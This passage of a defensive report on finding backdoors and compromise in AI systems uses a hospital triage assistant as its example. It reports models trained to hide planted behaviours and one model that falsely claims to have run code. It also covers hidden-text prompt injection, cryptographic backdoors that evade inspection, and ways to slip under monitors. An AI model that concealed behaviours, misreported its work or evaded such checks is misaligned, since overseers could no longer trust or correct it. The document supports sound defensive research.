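They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For most backdoors, the telltale words disappeared from the control's list, as they should. The exception was a backdoor that removed refusals. In one version of it, the control ranked words such as "sorry" and "illegal" as high as the backdoored model did, so the method had detected only that the fine-tuning involved refusals. The researchers' technique for finding triggers had the same weakness. It ranked a trigger word first or second for three of the five backdoors, but the trigger also ranked high in the controls.

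For the hospital, legitimate training could easily hide the signal. Fine-tuning on thousands of genuine letters would fill the list with medical words, and a backdoor from a few dozen poisoned letters might rank far down it. In these experiments, between 20% and 50% of the training examples carried the backdoor, and Petrowitsch and colleagues have not tested how quickly the methods degrade as that share shrinks.

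### Agents that question the model

An investigator agent is a language model that interviews another one. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 56 models, four for each of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being secretly loyal to a country. The researchers trained half the models on conversations that showed the behaviour and half on documents that described it, then trained all of them further not to reveal the behaviour when asked.

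The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat freely with the target and usually had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible hidden behaviours, and a run counted as a success if any was right. With chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. That tool used another model to write many varied openings, which the target continued as plain text rather than as replies to a user.

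Results depended heavily on how the target had been trained. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models trained on documents, but the gains were modest for models trained on conversations and largely vanished when those models also had the stronger training against confession. Tools that read the target's activations helped on some of the easier models but often reduced success on the harder ones. One designed to push the target towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the investigator often failed to benefit from good evidence because it did not use the tool enough, could not tell useful evidence from noise, or did not turn what it saw into a hypothesis.

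The hospital should be careful with these percentages. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, and an investigator that must give ten guesses will also give ten about a clean model. Most of the behaviours also showed up in ordinary conversation or on a recognisable subject. If only one odd phrase in a referral letter triggers the assistant's backdoor, the investigator would have to find that phrase by luck. A newer model would probably be a better investigator than Haiku 4.5, but that would not solve this problem.

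Guesses are still useful if there is a way to check them. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, propose teaching the suspect the behaviour in question and seeing how easily it learns. The tester collects a few hundred blatant examples and trains the model on them, but lets only a random 3% to 25% of the trainable weights change. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up even under this restriction. The result is a ratio:

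R = (behaviour score with few weights trained) / (score with all of them trained)

The tester then compares R with the figure for a model believed to be clean, or for unrelated behaviours in the same model.

Kane and colleagues first tried this on five models that misbehaved only when told that nobody would review their answers. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from clean versions, but training 5% of the weights distinguished all five. The method also distinguished seven models in the *AuditBench* collection from their clean parent, even though the training examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. However, the researchers had picked models that showed the behaviour clearly.

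Their most realistic test used a behaviour nobody had planted. Other researchers had found, after a long search for the right prompts, that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it has not. With 5% of the adapter's weights trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour and zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had not found.

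The hospital could use this method to check, for example, whether the assistant has a hidden tendency to delay cancer patients, even if no one knows the trigger. However, it would need a separate set of examples for each suspected behaviour, and a positive result would not show when the behaviour occurs. Kane and colleagues say they have not established the method's false-positive or false-negative rates.

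### How closely planted backdoors resemble real ones

Apart from a few naturally occurring behaviours, all these results come from models that researchers altered themselves. The backdoors they planted are probably easier to find than one a careful attacker would leave.

The most important difference is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Most of the models in *ToxScreen* had backdoors in 10% of their fine-tuning examples, while 0.00016% of the training data was enough in the October 2025 experiment. The absolute number of poisoned examples may not be very different, but in a small fine-tuning run they account for much of the change in the model. In a model trained from scratch, the same few hundred examples account for a tiny part of what the model learns, and there is no clean base model whose weights can be subtracted from its own.

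The triggers are also simple, such as the single-token trigger in *ToxScreen*, "pls". Hughes and colleagues say that the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model recognising its situation, such as being in real use rather than a test. They don't know how trigger recovery would work when a few tokens cannot describe the trigger. Most of the planted backdoors are also not designed to evade the test being used on them. When researchers acted as an attacker who knew the method, as with the whale penalty, the tests often did much worse.

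However, a real attacker could make a mistake that lets somebody set off the backdoor by accident. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases meaning Joe Biden, but it also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama. Some backdoored models also scored up to ten percentage points differently on a standard test of truthfulness, while their other scores barely changed.

A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than a negative one. Suppose the hospital thinks there is a 1% chance that a downloaded model has a backdoor. If Microsoft's scanner really catches 36 out of 41 backdoored models, a clean scan would reduce that chance to about 0.12%. If the attacker had read the paper and chosen a trigger the model would not repeat, the chance might stay close to 1%. The hospital should reject a model that fails any of these tests if it can't explain the failure, but it shouldn't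 relax its other precautions for a model that passes.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tests might close some of these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit to what they can detect. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved that an attacker who controls the training can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. An efficient test is one whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows.

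Their first construction uses digital signatures. For example, the choice between single and double spaces in a referral letter could spell out a short message and a signature. The tampered assistant checks the signature against the attacker's public key and marks the patient urgent if the signature is valid. For every other letter, it behaves exactly like the original. A tester who can only send letters and read the answers would have to forge a signature to notice any difference, and even someone who had intercepted one of the attacker's letters could not write a new one that triggers the backdoor. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which the hospital already relies on when it checks its model files. But someone who could inspect the assistant's inner workings might spot the signature check.

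The second construction defeats that inspection as well. It applies to certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker chooses numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern, then trains the rest of the network as usual on unaltered data. Even with the complete weights and training data, a tester could not tell these numbers from truly random ones without solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

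Nobody has proved the same for large language models trained in the usual way, but *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits* (Draguns et al., 2024) presents a partial result. It describes a backdoor built into the type of network that language models use. Testers cannot trigger the backdoor even with full access to the weights, although they might notice the unusual circuitry.

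These attackers are much more powerful than someone who slips 250 documents into a dataset, because they decide how the model is built. The second construction would also pass the replay checks described earlier. If an auditor repeats a training run with the same data, code and random numbers, the hashes will match even though the attacker chose those numbers. So if the hospital hires a company to fine-tune its assistant, the hospital should supply the random seed.

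*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2024) showed that a defender can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding out whether there is one. For example, suppose the correct answers follow a linear rule f, so that f(x + r) = f(x) + f(r). To get the answer for an input x, the defender picks a random r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. The model never receives x, so any trigger in x has no effect. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the result is wrong at most 2% of the time, and the defender can reduce that further by repeating this with new values of r and taking the most common answer.

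The proofs cover linear rules and some other well-structured kinds of function, but not medical triage. Nobody knows how to add a random letter to a referral and subtract it afterwards. The hospital could have another model paraphrase each letter before the assistant reads it, which would probably destroy a trigger that depends on double spaces or an exact phrase. However, there is no proof that paraphrasing works, and a paraphrase that dropped the word "suspected" or "cancer" could do as much harm as the backdoor.

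## Detecting compromise in a running system

A model that has passed every available test may still contain a backdoor, and an intruder may change the assistant after it goes into service. The hospital therefore needs automatic alarms on the running system. The most reliable alarms each detect a narrow kind of change. Alarms based on the assistant's behaviour detect much more, but they also go off when nothing is wrong.

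### Alarms that seldom go off by mistake

A hash mismatch when the serving software loads the weights has few innocent causes, such as a damaged disk or an engineer who forgot to update the stored hash. Staff can check for these quickly. The hospital can hash the system prompt and the clinic's rules in the same way.

A decoy credential is a fake password or key that opens nothing. The hospital might leave one in a settings file on the assistant's server, labelled as the booking system's administrator key. No legitimate program uses it, so the booking system can raise an alarm the first time anyone tries it. The alarm would mean that an intruder, a curious employee or the assistant itself had found and tried the key. If it was the assistant, the alarm would not show whether a letter had hijacked it or it had looked for extra permissions without instruction. A lack of alarms is only weak evidence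 that the system is secure, because an intruder who has a real password doesn't need the decoy.

The assistant's job is so narrow that its tool calls should follow almost the same pattern for every letter: it looks up a rule, sets an urgency and makes one booking. A booking with no letter behind it, or a request to export the patient list, would justify an alarm. SC Media suggests similar rules for agents in general but gives no test results. Its rules would raise an alarm if an agent used a tool outside its task, if its credentials appeared somewhere unexpected, or if its output rose more than three standard deviations above the past average. If the lengths of the assistant's outputs followed a bell curve, the last rule would flag about one in 740 by chance, which at 340 letters a day means a false alarm about every two days.

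Ordinary network and account monitoring is still useful. The assistant handles about 100 megabytes of text a day, so if someone copied 16 gigabytes of weights to an outside address overnight, the transfer would stand out. But a thief who spread the copying over 160 days would only double the usual traffic. A login to the assistant's account from a ward laptop would also be suspicious, since only the assistant's server should use that account.

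### What network and endpoint monitoring misses

According to ExecutiveGov, NIST's IR 8621, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), warns that monitoring networks, endpoints (individual computers) and identities (accounts) may miss prompt injection, changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. The report, published on 2 November, covers a May workshop in which more than 400 people took part.

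In the example of the letter with white text, only the letter's text and the urgency the assistant chose would reveal the attack. Network monitoring would record a letter arriving from a surgery that writes every day, then a normal connection to the booking system. Endpoint monitoring would find no new program on the server, and identity monitoring would find the assistant using its own account from its usual machine.

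Participants recommended "reasoning-layer telemetry", which records what happens inside an AI system between its input and its actions. SC Media objects that most systems in service do not expose their internal reasoning, so a plan that depends on this telemetry would require evidence nobody can collect. It instead recommends recording what the agent had available at each step, what it selected and what came back. The hospital's recorder already captures this information, which would be enough to find the white text. SC Media also advises sending these records to the security tools that staff already use, because they probably would not watch a separate console.

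### How false alarms bury real ones

The hospital could also run a detector that reads every letter and flags possible hidden instructions. Even a detector that looks very accurate can produce mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare.

Suppose an AI company runs an attack detector on a million requests, five of which are attacks. The detector catches four of the five and wrongly flags 0.1% of the ordinary requests. It raises about 1,000 false alarms and four true ones, so only about 0.4% of its alarms are real. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, one person would need about 167 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check them all.

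The hospital would take about eight years to receive a million letters, so the same detector would give it roughly 124 false alarms a year, or one every three days. Staff could handle that many. But if attacks were equally rare there, they would check about 250 harmless letters for every real attack and would find it difficult to stay alert.

Requiring an alarm from a second detector before calling anyone reduces the workload. If the second detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary requests, and the two make their mistakes independently, only about ten false alarms per million requests remain. However, if each detector catches 80% of attacks, both will flag only 64%, or about three of the five. The mistakes may also not be independent, because a strangely formatted letter from a new surgery could set off both detectors. The hospital should let a decoy or a hash mismatch raise an alarm by itself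 and require supporting evidence only for the noisier signals.

### Re-running the same letters every day

A reference set is a fixed collection of test inputs with known correct answers. The hospital could write realistic referral letters, keep them out of the training data and run them through the assistant every night. A sudden fall in its accuracy would suggest that someone had changed the weights, the system prompt or the serving software. The tests can also expose a false page if they use the live document store, but they will almost certainly miss a backdoor.

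Small declines take many letters to detect. To compare two separate samples with pass rates p₁ and p₂, the number of letters needed in each is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall. For a fall from 95% to 93%, the formula gives about 2,200 letters in each sample.

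Using the same letters each time reduces the number needed, because the hospital can count how many individual answers changed. If 3% of the letters go from right to wrong and 1% go from wrong to right, about 780 letters are enough to detect the same two-point fall. But a 5% false-alarm rate is too high for a nightly test, since it would produce about 18 false alarms a year. With separate samples, cutting the rate to 0.1% would raise the number of letters needed from 2,200 to about 4,800.

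The hospital should also run the set before it installs a new version. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block a language model update if it breaks the user's written rules. One of the hospital's rules might be that every letter mentioning suspected cancer gets an urgent appointment.

### Adding up small changes

A nightly test that looks only at the latest result wastes information when performance declines slowly. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small deviations until they become convincing:

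S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the number of failures on day t, and k is an allowance set somewhat above the normal daily number. The sum, S, grows when failures exceed k and shrinks when they fall below it, but never drops below zero. The hospital raises an alarm when S passes a threshold, h.

Suppose an operator runs 400 reference letters a night and normally sees 20 failures. To detect a rise to 28, it sets k at 24, halfway between the two rates, and h at 20.

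| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures | 19 | 22 | 27 | 29 | 26 | 30 | 28 | 31 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 3 | 8 | 10 | 16 | 20 | 27 |

Any one of these counts could be due to chance, but S passes 20 on day 8. S was last at zero on day 2, so the problem probably began on day 3, and staff know which patients' letters to recheck first. With these settings, a rise to 28 failures takes about six days to detect on average, and false alarms should be years apart if the daily counts vary independently.

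*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies the same rule within a single prompt. It adds up how unpredictable each successive token is, to find where ordinary text ends and a string designed to manipulate the model begins.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of how medical AI degrades, describes CUSUM as effective for subtle, gradual changes. However, the settings may not transfer between models. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a CUSUM rule tuned on GPT-4o-mini detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The hospital should therefore retune k and h whenever it installs a new model. An attacker who knew k could keep the failures just below it, so that S kept falling back towards zero.

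### Whether an API still serves the same model

Many hospitals would send each letter to a vendor's model through an API, a connection that lets one program use another, so they would have no weights to hash. Vendors also disclose little about what they run. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined seven companies that host models and found that only one disclosed whether it had compressed the weights by storing them with fewer digits.

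OpenAI has returned a code with some API responses to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent a fixed prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names over two months. No single code accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's responses, even when the name included a date that users take to mean a fixed version. A customer who treated every new code as a possible compromise would therefore be investigating constantly.

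Other researchers test the model's output instead. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the model the single letter "x" and requests one token in reply, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to a token. These numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model, so the test collects ten replies on each of two dates and compares their averages. It then shuffles the twenty replies into two random groups many times. If the shuffled groups seldom differ as much as the real ones, something has probably changed.

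Monitoring a model hourly with this test would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while an earlier method that compares longer answers would cost $146. The test could detect a model that had received one extra step of ordinary fine-tuning. Like the two rival methods, it was worse at detecting LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources and changes the weights much less. An intruder might choose LoRA to avoid detection.

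Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 model services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None of the four companies they asked confirmed any. They found no changes in OpenAI's 19 services. This suggests that many of the shifting codes in Ristea and Mavroudis's later study may reflect differences too small to matter, although the two studies cover different months.

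Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model without log-probabilities, which only 23% of the services they could reach returned. They search for prompts on which two answers are almost exactly tied. An unchanged model sometimes gives one answer and sometimes the other, even at its least random setting. A slight change in the weights breaks the tie, and the model then gives the same answer every time. With an exact tie, an unchanged model would give the same answer three times in a row with probability 1/4, and would do so on all five prompts in the test about once in 1,000 tries. In 23 days of monitoring 53 services, the test flagged eight lasting changes. A public changelog confirmed one, in which Together AI had replaced a Mistral model with a different, larger one.

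The risk is greater with unofficial resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 model services from three such resellers, and 11 failed an identity check. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues treat a match with another model as supporting evidence of a swap, not proof.

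Even an honest vendor moves requests between machines and changes numerical precision, so *Ventor-QTest* (2026) models a service as varying from one period to the next. The hospital should therefore collect its baseline at several times of day and over several weeks. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest vendor could recognise the test queries and send only those to the genuine model. Realistic referral letters mixed into the day's traffic would be much harder to recognise than a request consisting of the letter "x", so the hospital should send them every night in addition to running the short "x" test every hour.

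### Drift, a silent update or an attack

The most useful first step after an alarm is to rerun real letters from before the trouble began, with the same retrieved pages. This takes more than one rerun because answers can vary by chance. If the assistant now gives different answers, the system has changed. If the answers are the same, the cause is more likely to be in the new letters or pages.

| Evidence | Drift in the letters | Vendor's silent update | Attack |
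|---|---|---|---|
| Old letters, run again | Same answers | Often different | Different if someone changed the model or system prompt; the same if the attack arrived in a letter |
| Timing | Usually gradual, but sudden with a new template | Sudden, or in steps as the vendor extends the update | Any |
| Cases affected | Surgeries whose letters changed | Often many kinds of case, for other customers too | Often one sender or one kind of patient |
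| Decoys and account records | Nothing unusual | Nothing unusual | Sometimes an alarm |

The hospital can sometimes tell drift from an attack this way. If every error comes from surgeries that adopted a new template in the same week, and the system still handles the old letters correctly, drift is the likely cause. If hashes show a change to the system prompt that nobody approved, the hospital should assume an attack until someone explains it.

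An update by a vendor and an intrusion at the vendor can look identical from outside. According to the 2025 paper by Chauvin and colleagues, a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on the social network X three times that year. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the third. A customer who detected all three changes through testing would still have needed xAI to explain the cause of each. Statistical tests on a model's text don't separate the causes either. The test in *You've Changed* (2025) detects a replaced model but also reacts to subtle prompt injection.

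Slow poisoning is the hardest kind of compromise to distinguish from drift. If the hospital retrains the assistant every month and one surgery's letters gradually cause it to underrate a certain kind of patient, the decline in performance will look like a change in the patients. The hospital could test for poisoning by retraining without that surgery's letters, provided it can identify them from the provenance record.

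### Three faults at Anthropic

This kind of monitoring can miss problems, as an accident at Anthropic showed. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure faults made some of its Claude models give worse answers. Anthropic regularly ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tried changes on small groups of users first, but the evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, according to the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

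The first fault began on 5 August, when some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected about 0.8% of requests until a routine change on 29 August sent more traffic to those servers. The second began on 25 August and occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. In the third, new code for choosing tokens exposed a compiler bug that sometimes discarded the most probable token. Complaints started in early August, but Anthropic did not open its investigation until late that month. It deployed a fix for the first fault on 4 September and finished extending it to every platform on 18 September.

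Chauvin and colleagues (2026) mention that the faults went undetected for weeks and affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests at their peak. The 16% is correct, but it describes the worst hour, on 31 August, when users had already been complaining for weeks. Anthropic also reports that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. This is compatible with the much lower share of requests affected. If 0.8% of messages were misrouted, each independently, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

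The early phase would have been hard to detect with any general test. If a test had a 95% pass rate and every misrouted request failed, misrouting 0.8% of requests would lower the rate to about 94.2%. By the formula above, detecting that fall would take about 12,500 prompts in each sample. Anthropic says Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so the real effect was probably smaller. If only a quarter of the misrouted requests failed, that number would rise to about 190,000. A simple check for Thai characters in English answers would have been far more sensitive to the second fault, and Anthropic has since added one.

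Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing on its production systems. But in March and April 2026, three more changes made Claude Code worse, this time in the product's own software and settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that neither staff use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. One cause was a system prompt instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of testing. Only a broader set of evaluations revealed a 3% drop.

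According to InfoQ (2026), an outside user, Stella Laurenzo, found signs of the decline by analysing 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 sessions. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but InfoQ considers the symptoms she reported a close match to it.

Nobody was trying to hide these faults. An intruder who damaged only a few answers in a thousand and avoided the topics in the reference set could probably go unnoticed for at least as long. Users' complaints were an essential signal both times, but in 2025 Anthropic had no clear way to connect them to its recent changes. The hospital can prepare by attaching the case number to every complaint from a nurse and recording complaints on the same timeline as changes to the assistant.

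## What human overseers can detect

User complaints helped expose the faults at Anthropic after its own tests had missed them. The hospital will depend on people too. Suppose a nurse must now confirm each urgency level the assistant sets before it books the appointment. Experiments on similar jobs suggest she would catch most of the wrong levels if they were common, but a much smaller share if they were rare.

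### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reprints the full text. The provider must supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand what it can and cannot do, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and override it. Overseers must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar. The provider must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

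A stricter rule covers face recognition and other remote biometric identification. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must verify it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and those are some of the most likely uses of these systems.

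The Act doesn't specify how many of the assistant's mistakes the nurse should catch. Article 14 takes effect on the same dates as the logging rules.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that oversight works only if people reliably detect errors. They analyse this task using signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell errors from correct outputs (sensitivity) and how readily they report an error (threshold).

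The nurse scores a hit when she queries a wrong urgency and a false alarm when she queries a correct one. The theory assumes that every letter arouses some amount of suspicion in her, higher on average when the urgency is wrong, and that she queries the letter if her suspicion passes the threshold. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) defines it. The hospital can calculate it from two rates:

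d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(80%) is 0.84 and z(10%) is −1.28. If the nurse queries 80% of the wrong urgencies and 10% of the correct ones, her d′ is 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.1. If her d′ were zero, she would query correct and wrong urgencies equally often, and her queries would not help the hospital tell them apart.

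The same nurse can produce very different results by moving her threshold. All three rows below have a d′ of 2.1.

| When she queries a letter | Wrong urgencies caught | Correct urgencies queried | Needless queries in a day of 340 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only when the mistake looks blatant | 42% | 1% | 3 |
| When something looks odd | 80% | 10% | 34 |
| At the slightest doubt | 95% | 30% | 102 |

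The best threshold depends on how common mistakes are and what each kind of error costs. If p is the share of urgencies that are wrong, she should query a letter when what she sees is at least β times as likely with a wrong urgency as with a correct one, where

β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

If one urgency rating in 1,000 is wrong, and missing an error is as bad as making a needless query, β is 999 and she should query almost nothing. If overlooking a cancer is 1,000 times as bad as a needless query, β falls to about 1. A manager who complains about slow bookings is in effect telling her that false alarms are bad, and she will probably raise her threshold.

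Langer and colleagues sort the influences on detection into task, system and personal factors. The theory is useful to the hospital because it separates two problems that have different remedies. Training in spotting hidden text could raise a nurse's sensitivity, but it won't help one who already sees the faults and is afraid to hold up the queue. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports that the design of an AI aid can shift people's thresholds while their overall accuracy looks the same, and that expertise did not prevent this. A hospital that tracked only accuracy could therefore fail to notice that a new screen layout had led its nurses to miss more cancers and query fewer routine cases.

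### Why people miss rare faults

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

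Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether experts doing their real jobs miss more targets when targets are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognising an added scan. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans in a single session, knowing that it was a study. They missed 12% of the cancers, whereas the practice had missed 30% during normal work. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed, and at least one of them found each of the other eight.

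Researchers usually explain the effect as a change of threshold. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes the typical pattern, in which both hits and false alarms fall as targets become rarer. The mammography results fit this only partly. False alarms were 27% in the study session and 20% in normal work. Combined with the hit rates, these give a d′ of about 1.8 and 1.4, so the radiologists may also have been worse at telling the scans apart in normal work. However, the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant, and a laboratory session differs from a clinic in other ways.

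Overseers are also more likely to miss rare kinds of fault. In a baggage-screening game, players looked for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. A nurse might therefore become good at catching ordinary misjudgements but still miss a letter with white text, because she may never have seen one before.

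However, an attack that alters many letters gives a nurse many chances to notice an error, while an attack on a single patient gives her only one. Even the nurse who catches only 42% of wrong urgencies would query at least one of ten altered letters more than 99% of the time, if she catches each one independently. Somebody would still have to connect that query with others to recognise the attack, because she also makes about three needless queries a day.

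### Long shifts and trust in the machine

Attention also declines with time. In an experiment published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed roughly 15% of the jumps in the first half-hour and over 25% after that.

Automation bias is another problem, because people check less carefully when they expect a machine to check for them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave some volunteers in a simulated flight task a computer aid that usually warned them of events on their instruments. When the aid failed to warn them, they caught 59% of the events, while volunteers with no aid caught 97%. People can also make errors because they follow a machine's advice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when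 an AI showed them a wrong answer. It also cites an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in them.

Article 14 relies on awareness as a remedy, but the evidence that it works is modest. Warning people that an AI can make mistakes reduces how much of its bias they pick up. But in one experiment, people who were warned still made more errors with AI support than people who worked without it.

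In a trial from January 2026, human overseers missed some of an AI's errors and also overruled it when it was right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a human second reader checked mammograms after an AI had read them. The human readers missed a cancer in 45 of 1,760 readings. The AI had also missed the cancer in 32 of those, and in the other 13 the AI had flagged it but the human dismissed it. These counts don't show how many of the AI's misses the humans corrected, and some of the 32 tumours may have been hard to see. But they are a reason to doubt that a nurse and an AI assistant will miss different things.

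### Approving an agent's actions

Claude Code normally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026, users were approving 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

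Most of the commands were probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Hyrax, a software blog, relays a more informative test from Anthropic. Testers saw 1,053 dangerous commands among their permission requests and stopped 143, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

If nearly all requests in ordinary use are safe, the 3% that users refuse is roughly their false-alarm rate. Combined with the testers' 13.6%, it gives a d′ of about 0.8, far below the imaginary nurse's 2.1. The estimate is rough because the two rates come from different groups, and users also refuse safe commands that they don't want.

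Anthropic's automatic classifier stopped 937 of the same dangerous commands (89%) and missed 116. It is not subject to fatigue, but someone who learned which commands it passes could get the same ones past it every time. The company now uses it by default on most plans in place of the individual requests. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these detection results, since it reports that business customers who use the automatic mode produce about 25% more code changes.

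Replacing the nurse with a second AI model would not remove the threshold problem either. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. The models caught more than 99% of the recommendations that broke one of the user's requirements, but some models also rejected many correct ones. The worst model rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw only the recommendation and the reviews, and 96% when it also saw a long account of how the assistant had checked its work. Adding this account barely changed the results for two Claude models. The models could always see the review that exposed each error, so the experiment did not test whether they can detect errors that an attacker has hidden.

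### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a system called MCAS, which pushed the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The system used one sensor at a time, so a single faulty reading could activate it. In its safety assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and counter it within seconds. Partly for that reason, it rated such a failure as major, two grades below catastrophic. Faulty readings activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and 346 people died in the two crashes.

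The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to an MCAS activation alone. In the real flights, the bad sensor reading also made the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off speed and altitude alerts, so the pilots had to work out which problem to deal with first. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the outcome catastrophic. Boeing kept its assumption about how pilots would respond, and the pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

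The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. A third pilot happened to be in the cockpit, and the crew switched off the motor that MCAS was using and landed safely. Indonesian investigators found that the captain's written report did not mention that the control column had shaken or that the crew had switched off the motor, so the next crew did not know what had happened.

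A hospital procedure that reads "the nurse notices the error and stops the assistant" contains the same kind of assumption. Testing it with a single wrong urgency rating on a quiet afternoon would repeat Boeing's mistake. An intruder who edited the system prompt might also cause double bookings and a stream of angry calls from surgeries. A realistic drill should include these problems, and the nurses taking part should not be told what the fault is.

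### Whether oversight rules make systems safer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that people cannot do the oversight they require. He argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems. An agency can justify buying a faulty algorithm by promising that a person will check it, then blame that person when it fails. He proposes requiring agencies to show in advance that the algorithm is suitable and that the proposed oversight works, and then to submit their case to public review.

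Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they set out four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must know enough about the system and the effects of her interventions, and have the power to change what happens. She must also be in control of her own actions, which exhaustion or threats can prevent, and want to do the job properly. At the hospital, this would mean that the nurse has the original letter and a few minutes to read it, and can overrule the assistant without asking anyone.

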